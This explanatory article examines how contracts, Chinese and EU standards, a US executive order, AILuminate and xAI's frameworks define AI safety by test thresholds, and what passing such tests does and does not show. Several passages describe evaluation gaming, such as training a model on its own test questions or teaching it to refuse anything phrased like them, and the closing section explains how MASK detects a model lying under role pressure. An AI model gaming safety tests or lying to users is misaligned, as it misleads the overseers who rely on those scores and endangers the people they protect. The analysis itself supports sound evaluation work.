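# Defining "safe" by a test: how AI standards, laws and contracts use named evaluations, and whether passing them means a system is safe

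## What does it mean to define "safe" by a test?

A test-based definition of safety is a definition under which an AI system counts as safe if it reaches a set score on a particular test. Legislators, standards bodies, AI developers and commercial lawyers all write rules of this kind, or looser ones in which a test plays a smaller part. An invented clause from a contract for an AI assistant shows the pattern at its barest:

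> "The supplier shall deliver a safe assistant. An assistant is safe if at least 90 percent of its answers to Test T contain none of the listed harms."

Test T is the named evaluation, the specific test, benchmark or test procedure that a legal or contractual text identifies. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. The 90 percent is the threshold, the score at which the text treats a system as passing. The buyer presumably wants an assistant that is unlikely to do serious harm once people start using it, and that is the target property.

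An assistant can meet the 90 percent formula and still be dangerous. The formula allows one harmful answer in ten, so an assistant that handles 10,000 questions a day like those in Test T could give 1,000 harmful answers daily and still be "safe" under the contract. An insult counts as much as a poison recipe if both are on the list, and harms missing from the list do not count. If the supplier later lets the assistant send e-mail and make payments, the test gives no information about those actions because it scores only answers.

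An assistant can also fail the test and still be safe enough for its intended use. Suppose Test T consists of questions written to provoke harm, and the buyer wants the assistant to sort invoices for twelve accountants. A score of 89 percent puts the supplier in breach, though the assistant may be safe enough for that work. If a supplier meets the formula, a judge might or might not also hold it to the separate promise of a safe assistant. That depends on how courts read definitions, which lawyers dispute.

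### Four jobs for a test

In the sample clause the score settles the matter. Drafters can also give a test less to do, or something else to do entirely.

| Job of the test | Illustration |
|---|---|
| It defines safety | "An assistant is safe if it scores at least 90 percent on Test T." |
| It creates a presumption of safety | "The buyer shall treat an assistant that scores at least 90 percent on Test T as safe unless evidence shows otherwise." |
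| It serves as one piece of evidence | "In judging whether the assistant is safe, the buyer shall consider its score on Test T and its record of incidents." |
| It decides which systems a rule covers | "A developer whose model scores above 60 percent on Test U, a test of hacking skill, shall file a safety report." |

The differences matter most when something goes wrong. Say the assistant scored 93 percent and then gave hospital patients dangerous advice about doses. If the score defines safety, the supplier can rely on it, and the buyer has to find some other ground of complaint. If the score creates a presumption of safety, the buyer can use the dosing answers to show that the assistant was unsafe, but has the burden of proof. European Union product law has a presumption of this kind, called the presumption of conformity, which treats compliance with a recognised standard as compliance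 with the law until someone shows otherwise. If the score is only evidence, a judge weighs it against the dosing answers without favouring either at the outset.

Test U differs because crossing its threshold shows nothing about safety. A high score means that the model is capable enough to deserve attention, so its developer takes on duties that the developer of a weaker model does not have, and may therefore prefer a low score. A poor test of coverage lets a dangerous system escape the rule altogether, whereas a poor definition of "safe" results in that system being certified as safe.

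### Why drafters name tests

"Safe" is an expensive word to argue about, and the legal economist Louis Kaplow supplied the usual framework for thinking about that expense. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, separated two kinds of legal command by the moment at which somebody fills in their content. A lawmaker who writes a rule fills it in before people act, as with a speed limit of 90 kilometres an hour. A lawmaker who writes a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed, leaves a court or agency to fill it in afterwards. ("Standard" here means a vague legal requirement, and has nothing to do with the technical standards that engineering bodies publish.)

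A rule takes more work to write, since the lawmaker has to decide its content in advance. It is easier to apply, and people can know beforehand what it requires, as drivers do when they read a speed limit sign. The rule is drafted once but saves effort each time it is applied, so it is most useful where many people face much the same decision. Because lawmakers can't foresee every case, rules catch some harmless conduct and miss some harmful conduct, which lawyers call over- and underinclusiveness. The invoice-sorting assistant and the assistant with payment powers illustrate these two errors. Kaplow also distinguished when a command's content is decided from how complex the command is. The 90 percent formula is a simple rule. A complex rule, with a dozen tests and a different threshold for each use, would fit more cases but take more work.

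Contracts involve the same choice, though by degrees. Under the definition Thomas (2025) uses, a contract term is precise to the extent that its drafter determines its content, and vague to the extent that whoever later interprets it does. *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design* (Scott and Triantis, 2006) describes the choice as one about who picks the "proxy", the fact a court will use as a stand-in for what the parties care about. Parties who order a widget weighing ten pounds pick the proxy when they sign, while parties who order one "of merchantable quality" leave a court to decide later whether and how much the widget's weight matters, along with all its other features.

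A dispute over beer shows how a court handles a vague contract term. The brewer Falstaff bought the Ballantine business, agreed to pay the seller a royalty on sales, and promised its "best efforts" to keep sales high. The contract didn't say how to measure best efforts, so when the seller sued, the judge had to choose a measure. He used the sales of two other brewers, Rheingold and Schaefer, which were roughly similar in size and sold in roughly the same area. A contract that required only "a safe assistant" would put a judge in the same position, with experts on both sides arguing over which AI tests count.

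Contract theorists point out that parties can enforce only what a third party can verify. The stock example is a worker's effort, which the worker knows but a court cannot observe. Scott, in *The Law and Economics of Incomplete Contracts*, notes that courts often lack the information to assess what the parties did. An AI assistant's safety is harder still to verify, because it concerns harms that may occur over years of use, and even the supplier does not know the odds. A test score is easier to verify, because an arbitrator can have someone run Test T again if the same versions of the test and the assistant still exist.

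Scott and Triantis think that economists draw the line between verifiable and unverifiable facts too sharply. On their account a fact is unverifiable when proving it at trial costs more than the better incentives are worth, so that verification has a price and an error rate. Their worked example is a widget with either a plain or a premium veneer:

- The premium veneer raises the widget's value to the buyer from $600 to $1,000, and raises the seller's cost from $500 to $700. The joint gain from the better veneer is therefore $200.
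- The contract sets damages of $400 for delivering the plain one.
- The two sides would spend $100 between them on evidence, and the court would still make mistakes. It would hold the seller liable 75 percent of the time if the veneer was plain, and less than 25 percent of the time if it was premium.

A seller who skimps on the veneer expects to pay $300 in damages (0.75 × $400), while one who makes the better veneer expects to pay less than $100. The difference is more than the $200 that the better veneer costs to make, so the seller makes it. The term is therefore worth having even though the court is often wrong.

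The same arithmetic applies to AI tests. An unreliable test can still be useful in a contract if the penalty multiplied by the difference between a careless and a careful supplier's chance of failing exceeds the extra cost of care. But making a score easy to verify does not create that difference. If dangerous and harmless assistants pass Test T about equally often, the penalty gives the supplier no reason to spend money on safety, even if a court can establish the score exactly.

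Circumstances can also change after the parties sign. In *Eastern Air Lines v. Gulf Oil* (1975), a long-term contract for jet fuel tied the price to a published listing for one grade of crude oil. The oil crisis and government regulation followed, and the listing stopped tracking the market price of crude. The court declined to choose a substitute. Scott and Triantis conclude that parties do better to name a specific proxy when their own knowledge at signing matters more than later events, and to leave the choice to a court when the right proxy depends heavily on those events. AI partly meets both conditions. The supplier knows far more about the assistant than a judge will, which favours naming a test, but assistants gain new functions quickly, and a test that suited the product at signing may suit it poorly a year later.

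This theory explains why naming a test can make sense, but it is weaker as an account of what drafters have in mind. Thomas, in *Rational Contract Design*, reports that academics accept the theory without dispute while practising lawyers have hardly heard of it, and objects that it ignores how negotiations usually go. Scott and Triantis themselves expected legislatures to choose less well than commercial parties, because a legislature has to settle its members' disagreements and may have its own reasons for giving a decision to a court or keeping it from one.

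### What a measurement leaves out

The 90 percent formula is an operational definition, which defines a concept by a procedure for measuring it. The idea comes from Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist whose laboratory produced pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone had achieved before. Every known gauge failed at those pressures, so he had to devise new ones and ask what "pressure" meant where no gauge yet worked. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he answered that a concept means nothing more than the set of operations used to measure it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he held that two sets of operations strictly speaking define two concepts, so length measured by ruler and length measured by light signal should have separate names. He would let them share a name if their results agreed wherever both methods worked. By that reasoning,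 an assistant that passes Test T and another that passes a rival test are "safe" in two different senses until someone shows that the tests agree.

Few philosophers now accept the doctrine in its strong form, and one objection applies directly to the sample clause. If "safe" just means scoring 90 percent on Test T, nobody can sensibly ask whether Test T is a good test of safety, because every measuring method is valid by convention. Yet people do ask, and the question makes sense to them, so they must mean something more by the word. This would be true even if everyone agreed on the test, just as worldwide agreement on the standard metre does not capture everything people mean by length. Bridgman conceded in 1938 that his formula went too far when taken out of context. Psychologists kept a more modest version of it. Edward Tolman, who studied problem-solving in rats, treated hunger as time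 since the last feeding because he could control that in an experiment, but he did not deny that hunger is a feeling.

Two companies may define "safe" however they please in a contract between them. But when the buyer repeats the word in a brochure, customers who have never seen the definition take it in its ordinary sense. Bridgman worried about this kind of problem in physics, writing that "our verbal machinery has no built-in cutoff". A drafter who replaced "safe" with "Test T-compliant" would lose no precision, and readers could see how much the supplier had promised.

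If "safe" means more than a test score, the test's validity matters. *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretation of a test score. A test is therefore valid or invalid only for a particular claim. The brief distinguishes a criterion, which people can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic, from a construct, which they cannot, such as intelligence. It proposes three questions for checking a claim: what exactly is the claim, what did the test measure, and do the two match? If an assistant scores 93 percent, "93 percent of its answers to Test T contained none of the listed harms" is a claim about a criterion, and the score is almost enough to support it. "This assistant is safe" is a claim about a construct and needs further evidence, for instance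 that assistants with high scores cause fewer injuries in use.

That evidence can fail because of a coverage gap, a part of the target property that the named evaluation does not test. Stanford HAI gives a parallel from mathematics. Solving a benchmark of International Mathematical Olympiad problems does not show that a model has the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, which also takes common sense, adaptability and much else that the problems leave out. Test T has a coverage gap because it does not test the upgraded assistant's payments and e-mails.

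Gaming is a different failure, in which someone raises the score without a matching improvement in the target property. A supplier could train the assistant on Test T's own questions, or teach it to refuse anything phrased like them. Gaming need not involve bad faith. UNSW's *what is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) illustrates this with a result from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. Paying teachers for high test scores may lead them to put less effort into things that are hard to measure, such as pupils' creativity, even though they are only doing what the school pays them to do.

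Scott and Triantis see this as an argument for vague terms. A supplier who knows the proxy can work on it alone and ignore everything else the buyer wanted, whereas one who doesn't know which proxy a court will choose does best to make the product good all round. They consider the objection that a supplier bound only by a vague term could neglect the work and, once sued, propose whichever measure makes the result look best. They reply that the buyer proposes measures too, and that a court has no general reason to prefer the supplier's. That may be true for ordinary goods, but an AI supplier has usually run many more tests on its product than the buyer has, and knows before the trial which of them look good.

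## Which laws and standards fix safety by a test score?

Few legal texts on AI name both a test and a score to reach. China's national standard for generative AI services is the closest to the invented clause about Test T and uses the same 90 percent figure. Virginia's law on police face recognition also sets a minimum score, on a federal accuracy test. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models uses scores to compare a new model with an earlier one. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 sets up a secret test to decide which models the government wants to examine before release. The better-known AI laws, such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, mostly prescribe procedures and let developers choose their own tests.

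### China's 90 percent rule

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), numbered GB/T 45654-2025, sets basic safety requirements for services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public. The administration issued it jointly with China's market regulator in April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. Section 5.2 requires a "qualified rate" of at least 90 percent. The qualified rate is the share of sampled output that contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups:

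- Eight concern what the standard calls socialist core values. They include incitement to subvert state power, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and harm to the national image.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for instance by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including harm to their health, reputation or privacy.
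- Two matter for services with higher safety needs, such as medical information or psychological counselling. They are grossly inaccurate content, and content that contains no gross error but is too unreliable to help the user.

The standard therefore covers more than the buyer in the invented contract had in mind. An answer that damages the national image counts against a model, just as one that endangers someone's health does. The Chinese word *anquan* in the standard's title can mean "safety" or "security", and the issuers' English title uses "security".

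Appendix B of the standard describes how to build three banks of questions, how many questions to draw at random, and what result to expect, but the standard doesn't include any questions itself.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that test for the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 for checking by people, 1,000 for checking by software | At least 90 percent of answers free of every listed risk, in both checks |
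| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | The model refuses at least 95 percent |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | The model refuses no more than 5 percent |

The banks must cover every language and type of output the service offers, and they must be updated at least once a month. Software checks rely on a keyword list and classifiers, which are models that sort content into categories. The keyword list must have at least 10,000 entries and be updated every week.

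Because each assessor builds its own question bank, two services that both score 93 percent may have answered different questions. Bridgman would have said that they were "safe" in two different senses. The appendix limits this variation by requiring at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so in a bank of 2,000 the assessor decides how to distribute the remaining 870.

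The 90 percent passing score applies to all the risks combined, and no single risk has its own. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a risk with 20 questions makes up one percent. A model that failed every question about endangering health would lose about one percentage point and could still pass. A model that failed every question on four of the political risks, at 50 questions each, would score about 90 percent if it made no other mistakes.

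The two smaller banks test whether a model refuses and answers the right questions. A model that declined to answer anything would produce no listed risks, so it would score 100 percent on the main test while being useless. Section 5.2 therefore requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously invite illegal content, and to answer all others. The bank of questions to answer covers China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender, age, occupation and health, all subjects that a nervous developer would be tempted to make the model avoid. A model that refused 16 out of 300 such questions would miss the target. The appendix lets the assessor of a specialised model leave out subjects outside the model's field, provided the assessor moves them to the bank of questions to refuse.

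The standard tolerates one bad answer in ten, but this figure isn't an estimate of what users will see, because the standard defines model-generated content as the model's direct output before any other processing. Users normally receive a service with further controls around the model. Section 6 requires providers to screen what users type, announce that they will suspend people who repeatedly enter illegal content, and employ staff to monitor quality and safety. The standard sets stricter limits for training data. A provider may not collect data from a source if more than 5 percent of a sample contains illegal or "unhealthy" information. After filtering, at least 96 percent of a hand-checked sample of 4,000 items should be clean, as should at least 98 percent of a larger sample checked by software.

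Passing the test isn't enough to comply, either. A service with a qualified rate of 99 percent still fails the standard if it has no channel for complaints, or if the provider trained on people's sensitive personal information without their separate consent. Uses such as medicine and finance also need protections "appropriate to the level of risk", but the standard gives no figure for these. The 90 percent threshold, which was the whole definition of "safe" in the invented contract, is here one necessary condition among dozens, most of which concern documents and procedures.

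Section 5.1 requires developers to treat the safety of output as a main measure of quality during training. One example it gives is to set up a bank of safety test questions, use it to "optimize the model", and test again afterwards. Appendix B then requires the assessor to check the training records for measures of this kind. The bank in section 5.1 has a slightly different name from the one used to calculate the qualified rate, but neither section 5.1 nor the instructions for the other bank require developers to keep the two separate. A company could therefore train its model on the questions it will later use to test it. The suggestion in section 5.1 is reasonable, because developers fix faults by finding the questions that make a model misbehave and training it to handle them. The monthly update also adds some questions that are new to the model, but the appendix doesn't specify how many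 must be new.

#### Legal status and registration

The letters GB/T mark a recommended national standard (mandatory ones carry GB alone), so ignoring this one is not in itself an offence. The main text states the 90 percent figure as a requirement, but the sample sizes and refusal percentages are part of a suggested method in Appendix B, which is labelled "for Reference".

The standard has practical force because of China's registration rules. The country's interim measures on generative AI, in force since 2023, require any provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Standardization Administration of China aims the standard mainly at those services and describes it as support for filing, registration, testing and evaluation, and as a reference for oversight departments and outside testing institutions.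 A provider that ignored the standard would probably have to convince the authorities in some other way that its service was safe, and might not succeed.

It is harder to establish how strictly officials apply the standard. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published an English translation of the Standardization Administration of China's text in 2026, considers it unclear how enforceable the more stringent measures are, given the fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. The organisations that drafted the standard include Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, as well as universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Industry participation is normal in standard-setting, and these firms know a great deal about testing models, but it means that some companies helped to choose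 the pass mark for their own models.

### Europe's comparison with an earlier model

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies that provide "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose effects could spread across society. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted the Code, and signing it is voluntary. According to the Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed that the Code is adequate.

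A signatory must identify the systemic risks of its model, analyse them, decide whether they are acceptable, and reduce them if they aren't. Four risks are always on the list: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. A company would learn little from repeating the whole process for a model that barely differs from its predecessor, so Appendix 2 reduces the work for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each systemic risk, so a model can qualify for less work on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

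A reference model has to meet three conditions:

1. It went on the market before the publication of the Code's safety chapter in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and the EU's AI Office has received the report on it.
2. The signatory knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for any other model about which the company has all the information that a full assessment would need, including the model's parameters.
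3. There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

The new model also has to meet three:

1. After looking for risks, the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. On relevant light-weight benchmarks that are at least state of the art, all of the new model's scores are lower than or equal to those of the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard minor gains in ability that bring no material increase in risk. It must have run the benchmarks under the Code's general rules for evaluations, which include quality requirements.
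3. There are no known differences between the two models, in design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has materially increased.

The signatory must also leave a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

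A low score counts in the new model's favour here, as it did with Test U, because the relevant benchmarks would measure capabilities such as skill at hacking or knowledge of dangerous biology. The Code doesn't name the benchmarks, so the company picks them, but they must be relevant and state of the art. A low score is also not enough by itself. If a new model matched the old one on every benchmark but could also operate a computer by itself, the third condition would apply, and the company could not ignore what it knew about the difference.

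Once a model qualifies, four duties fall away or shrink:

- The company need not bring in independent external evaluators to test the model for that risk before release (Appendix 3.5).
- It need not give outside evaluators free access after release, which would otherwise include the model's written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards (Measure 3.5).
- It need not send the AI Office an updated report every six months, provided that the model qualifies for every systemic risk the company has identified (Measure 7.6).
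- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model. If all of its models qualify, it need not publish a summary of its general safety framework either (Measure 10.2).

Each of these duties lets somebody outside the company look at its work, so the exemption removes people who might have found a mistake in the comparison that justified it. That leaves the AI Office, to which the company must still report on the model. Measure 7.3 requires the report to explain how both the reference model and the new one meet their conditions. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or to carry out everything it had skipped.

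Meeting the Code's conditions for a "safe reference model" also does not show that a model is safe. A model that was on sale before July 2025 can serve as a reference without having gone through the Code's risk assessment, as long as the company knows it well and nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. There is a practical case for this, because a year of use by millions of people provides evidence that no laboratory test can. But the absence of known disasters is weaker evidence about rare and extreme harms, which are the ones the Code addresses.

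If each model only has to match the one before it within a small margin, a long series of small increases might add up to a large one. The conditions seem to prevent this for newer models. A reference model released after July 2025 must have completed the full assessment, and Appendix 2 treats the exemptions as skipped parts of that assessment, so a model that took them apparently could not become the reference for the next. The drafters did not state this outright.

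The Code contains a second, looser comparison. A model is exempt from all the security measures in Commitment 6, which are meant to prevent its theft, if its abilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download. Guarding it would make little sense when thieves could get a better one free. The rule doesn't specify a benchmark, so a signatory and the AI Office could disagree about whether a model is "inferior" when it is better at some tasks and worse at others.

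According to the Code's opening section, following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. A company could therefore meet every condition in Appendix 2 and still be found not to have assessed its model properly.

### A classified threshold in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" that measures how capable AI models are at advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets that threshold after consulting officials including the National Cyber Director and the President's science adviser.

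The benchmark, like Test U, determines which models a rule covers. It measures only cyber ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at designing pathogens could fall outside the definition.

Under the order, the label has fairly light consequences. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development meets the definition. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners. All of this is voluntary, and under section 3 the order cannot be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The order also directs the Department of Homeland Security to help public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where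 appropriate.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), officials had to define the term by 1 August 2026. They appear to have met that deadline, but the definition is not public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the administration had finalised the framework by the beginning of August and kept it confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process productive. In mid-October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

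Developers can't train a model on test questions they have never seen, and a published list of hacking tasks might help hackers. These are reasons to hide the questions, but not the threshold. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, makes a comparison with export controls. For decades the government has published limits, such as the key length of encryption software or the performance of computer hardware, so that companies could work out their obligations, while keeping its own assessment methods classified. She proposes a similar public screen for AI, based on computing power or specified abilities.

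The order is peculiar as a legal rule because the government decides its content in advance, as Kaplow's lawmaker does when writing a speed limit, but doesn't tell developers what the threshold is. A developer has to ask about each model individually, and outsiders cannot tell whether officials apply the same threshold to everyone. Independent published results would help outsiders judge, but these have become scarcer. According to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), the small division of the Commerce Department that assesses new AI models had stopped publishing its research by November.

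The arrangement also may not be entirely voluntary. The title of Conner's article calls it a "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". De Mooy points out that while officials were developing the framework, the government used an export control order to shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. She thinks laboratories probably cooperate because resisting would leave them worse off. If she is right, crossing the secret threshold has considerably greater consequences than the text of the order suggests.

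### Grades that move with the field

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chatbots from MLCommons, a consortium that develops tests for AI systems. It has no legal force of its own, but it produces a grade from Poor to Excellent that a contract or procurement rule could easily adopt. MLCommons reports having more than 24,000 test prompts per language. Version 1.0 covers twelve kinds of hazard. It uses a group of specially trained AI models to judge whether each response violates the benchmark's written standard.

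The grade depends on how a system compares with others. MLCommons takes the two best-performing "accessible" systems, meaning models with fewer than 15 billion parameters whose weights anyone can download, and combines their results into one reference. The grades then follow from the number of violating responses:

- Poor means more than three times as many as the reference.
- Fair means more than one and a half times as many.
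- Good means between half and one and a half times as many.
- Very Good and Excellent lie below that range.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the reference gives 40 violating responses per 1,000 prompts. A system that gives 50 is graded Good, because it gives 1.25 times as many as the reference. If better small models then appear and the reference falls to 20, the same system gives 2.5 times as many and drops to Fair, even though the danger to its users hasn't changed.

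A relative grade suits buyers who want to know whether a product keeps up with its competitors, and the test's designers don't have to decide how many harmful answers are too many. MLCommons describes Good as a competitive level of safety given the current state of the art. The grade is less suitable as a legal definition. A contract that required "at least Good on AILuminate" without naming a version and a date would leave the parties to argue over whether the supplier had promised to meet the old reference or the new one. The Chinese standard's 90 percent threshold doesn't depend on how well other companies' models do, although the test questions change every month.

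Version 1.0 of the benchmark was in English, with other languages to follow. It tests single exchanges, so MLCommons excludes hazards that only appear over a longer conversation. In *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons warns against relying solely on the benchmark for a safety assessment and recommends also looking at assessments by qualified third parties. A drafter who defined "safe" solely by the benchmark's grade would be going against the advice of MLCommons, which awards the grade.

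MLCommons also offers a practice test for the "iterative in-house alignment of AI systems to the AILuminate benchmark". Developers can run it repeatedly and adjust their system between runs, much as section 5.1 of the Chinese standard suggests. Unlike the Chinese standard, however, MLCommons keeps a hidden set of prompts for the official test. Its rules on using its name require people to refer to each version of the test correctly, so a supplier shouldn't present a practice result as an official grade. A careful contract would also distinguish between practice results and official grades.

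### Texts that prescribe a process

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation controls its AI work. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard. The certificate shows that the organisation has a working procedure for assessing and treating risks, by criteria it set itself. Two certified companies could therefore run the same test on the same model and reach opposite decisions about releasing it, without either breaching the standard.

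California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they define and assess the thresholds at which a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The Act describes such a risk in terms of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. It leaves the choice of tests and thresholds to each company, but the state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a company departs from its own framework. A test score that a company chose for itself can therefore become legally enforceable.

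SB 53 uses computing power to decide whom it covers, whereas EO 14409 uses a test. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training begins, and officials can check it afterwards. But computing power is only a rough measure of danger. A small model with specialised training may be better at hacking than a much larger one, and a test of hacking skill would show that.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring test thresholds for some systems, though it does not set them. For "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that suit the system's purpose and that they have defined before testing. The Act leaves the details largely to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

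Under Article 40, a system that meets one of these standards is presumed to conform to the parts of the Act that the standard covers. If a standard set a passing score on a named benchmark for one of the Act's requirements, a provider that reached the score would be presumed to meet that requirement. The presumption only begins once the EU's *Official Journal* has published a reference to the standard. The standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025, so a provider needs to check the *Journal* for each standard before relying on it. Neither an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate nor signing the Code of Practice creates the presumption by itself.

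Voluntary commitments in the United States are also procedural. In September 2026 six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that commits them to internal controls, reviews and audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported in December that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. None of these milestones is a test score, so the auditor will measure each company mainly against standards that the company wrote.

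Process rules avoid the problem of tests going out of date, and they cover risks that have no good test. They are also harder to fail, because a company with a well-documented procedure may comply fully with ISO/IEC 42001 even if its model is dangerous. Under the Chinese threshold, a model with a qualified rate of 85 percent fails.

### The texts compared

| Text | Test | Threshold | Legal effect |
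|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45654-2025, Standardization Administration of China | Question banks that the assessor builds to a recipe | 90 percent of answers free of 31 risks; refusal rates of at least 95 and at most 5 percent | Recommended standard; supports filing and registration of services |
| Code of Practice, Appendix 2, European Commission | Light-weight benchmarks that the signatory selects | Scores no higher than the reference model's, plus conditions that don't depend on scores | Voluntary; reduces outside testing, reporting and publication |
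| Executive Order 14409, White House | Classified benchmarks of cyber ability | Not public | Decides which models the voluntary early-access framework covers |
| AILuminate, MLCommons | Prompts on twelve kinds of hazard | Grades relative to a reference built from two small open models | None, unless a contract or rule adopts it |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None named | None named | Voluntary certification of an organisation's procedures |
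| California's SB 53 | Developer's choice | Developer's choice | Binding; penalties for large developers that depart from their own framework |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider's choice, or a harmonised standard's | Provider must set it in advance | Binding; a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity once the *Official Journal* lists it |
| White House Accord | None among the reported milestones | None among the reported milestones | Voluntary |

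## How do AI developers' own safety frameworks use test thresholds?

Developers of the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, policies that set out which severe risks a company looks for in its models and how it decides whether to release them. The largest developers mostly describe worrying abilities in words and leave their staff to judge whether a model has them. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, came closer to the invented clause about Test T. For about ten months, its framework tied a model's release to two scores. One came from a test of lying, which the framework used as a proxy for the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

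### xAI's two pass marks

In February 2025 xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* listed benchmarks with placeholders for the thresholds. The entry for MASK, a benchmark of honesty, was "<X% lying on MASK (e.g. <50%)". Six tests of dangerous knowledge and skills had similar entries, as did four measures of a model's preferences, such as whether it favours outcomes that give it power. Some of the example figures were demanding. The figure for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks practical laboratory questions, was 15 percent, when expert virologists averaged 22.1 percent and the best language models scored 35.4 percent. The draft called safeguards adequate "only if" a model's scores were within the stated thresholds. xAI promised an updated version within three months.

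The update took six months. In the meantime, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the industry's standard safety report, according to Nolan (2025) in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The finished framework and a model card for Grok 4 are both dated 20 August 2025.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) had two thresholds, which the company called its "risk acceptance criteria":

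- For loss of control, a model's dishonesty rate on MASK had to be less than 1 in 2.
- For malicious use, a system had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries from an internal benchmark of biology and chemistry questions, which xAI developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio.

xAI kept the virology test and several others on its list of benchmarks, but without thresholds. It dropped the measures of power-seeking preferences and the "only if" sentence. It kept another passage from the draft, which said that the benefits of a particular release might outweigh the risks a benchmark had identified, for example if trusted defenders could make good use of a model with dangerous hacking skills. A failing score was therefore a strong reason against release but did not rule it out.

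xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), dated 30 December, kept both numbers and claimed to comply with California's SB 53. It also repeated a promise from August to add thresholds for other benchmarks. The next version went the other way. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in effect from 30 June, states neither number and does not name MASK. xAI now reviews "risk tiers" that it does not specify, adds safety margins, and bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". In one respect this text is stricter, because xAI commits itself to proceed only if it has found the risks acceptable, and the passage on accepting risks no longer has an exception for beneficial releases. But an outsider who reads a Grok model card can no longer check whether the model passed.

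### What MASK measures

MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, has about 1,000 questions, and each goes through three steps. In an invented example, a model is told to act as spokesman for a painkiller manufacturer and protect its sales, and a customer asks whether an overdose can damage the liver. The tester records the answer. In a separate conversation, the tester asks the model about liver damage without the role or the pressure, to find out what it believes. The tester then compares the two answers. The model has lied if it acknowledges the danger when asked neutrally but denies it to the customer. Giving the same wrong answer both times does not count as lying, so MASK measures honesty separately from accuracy.

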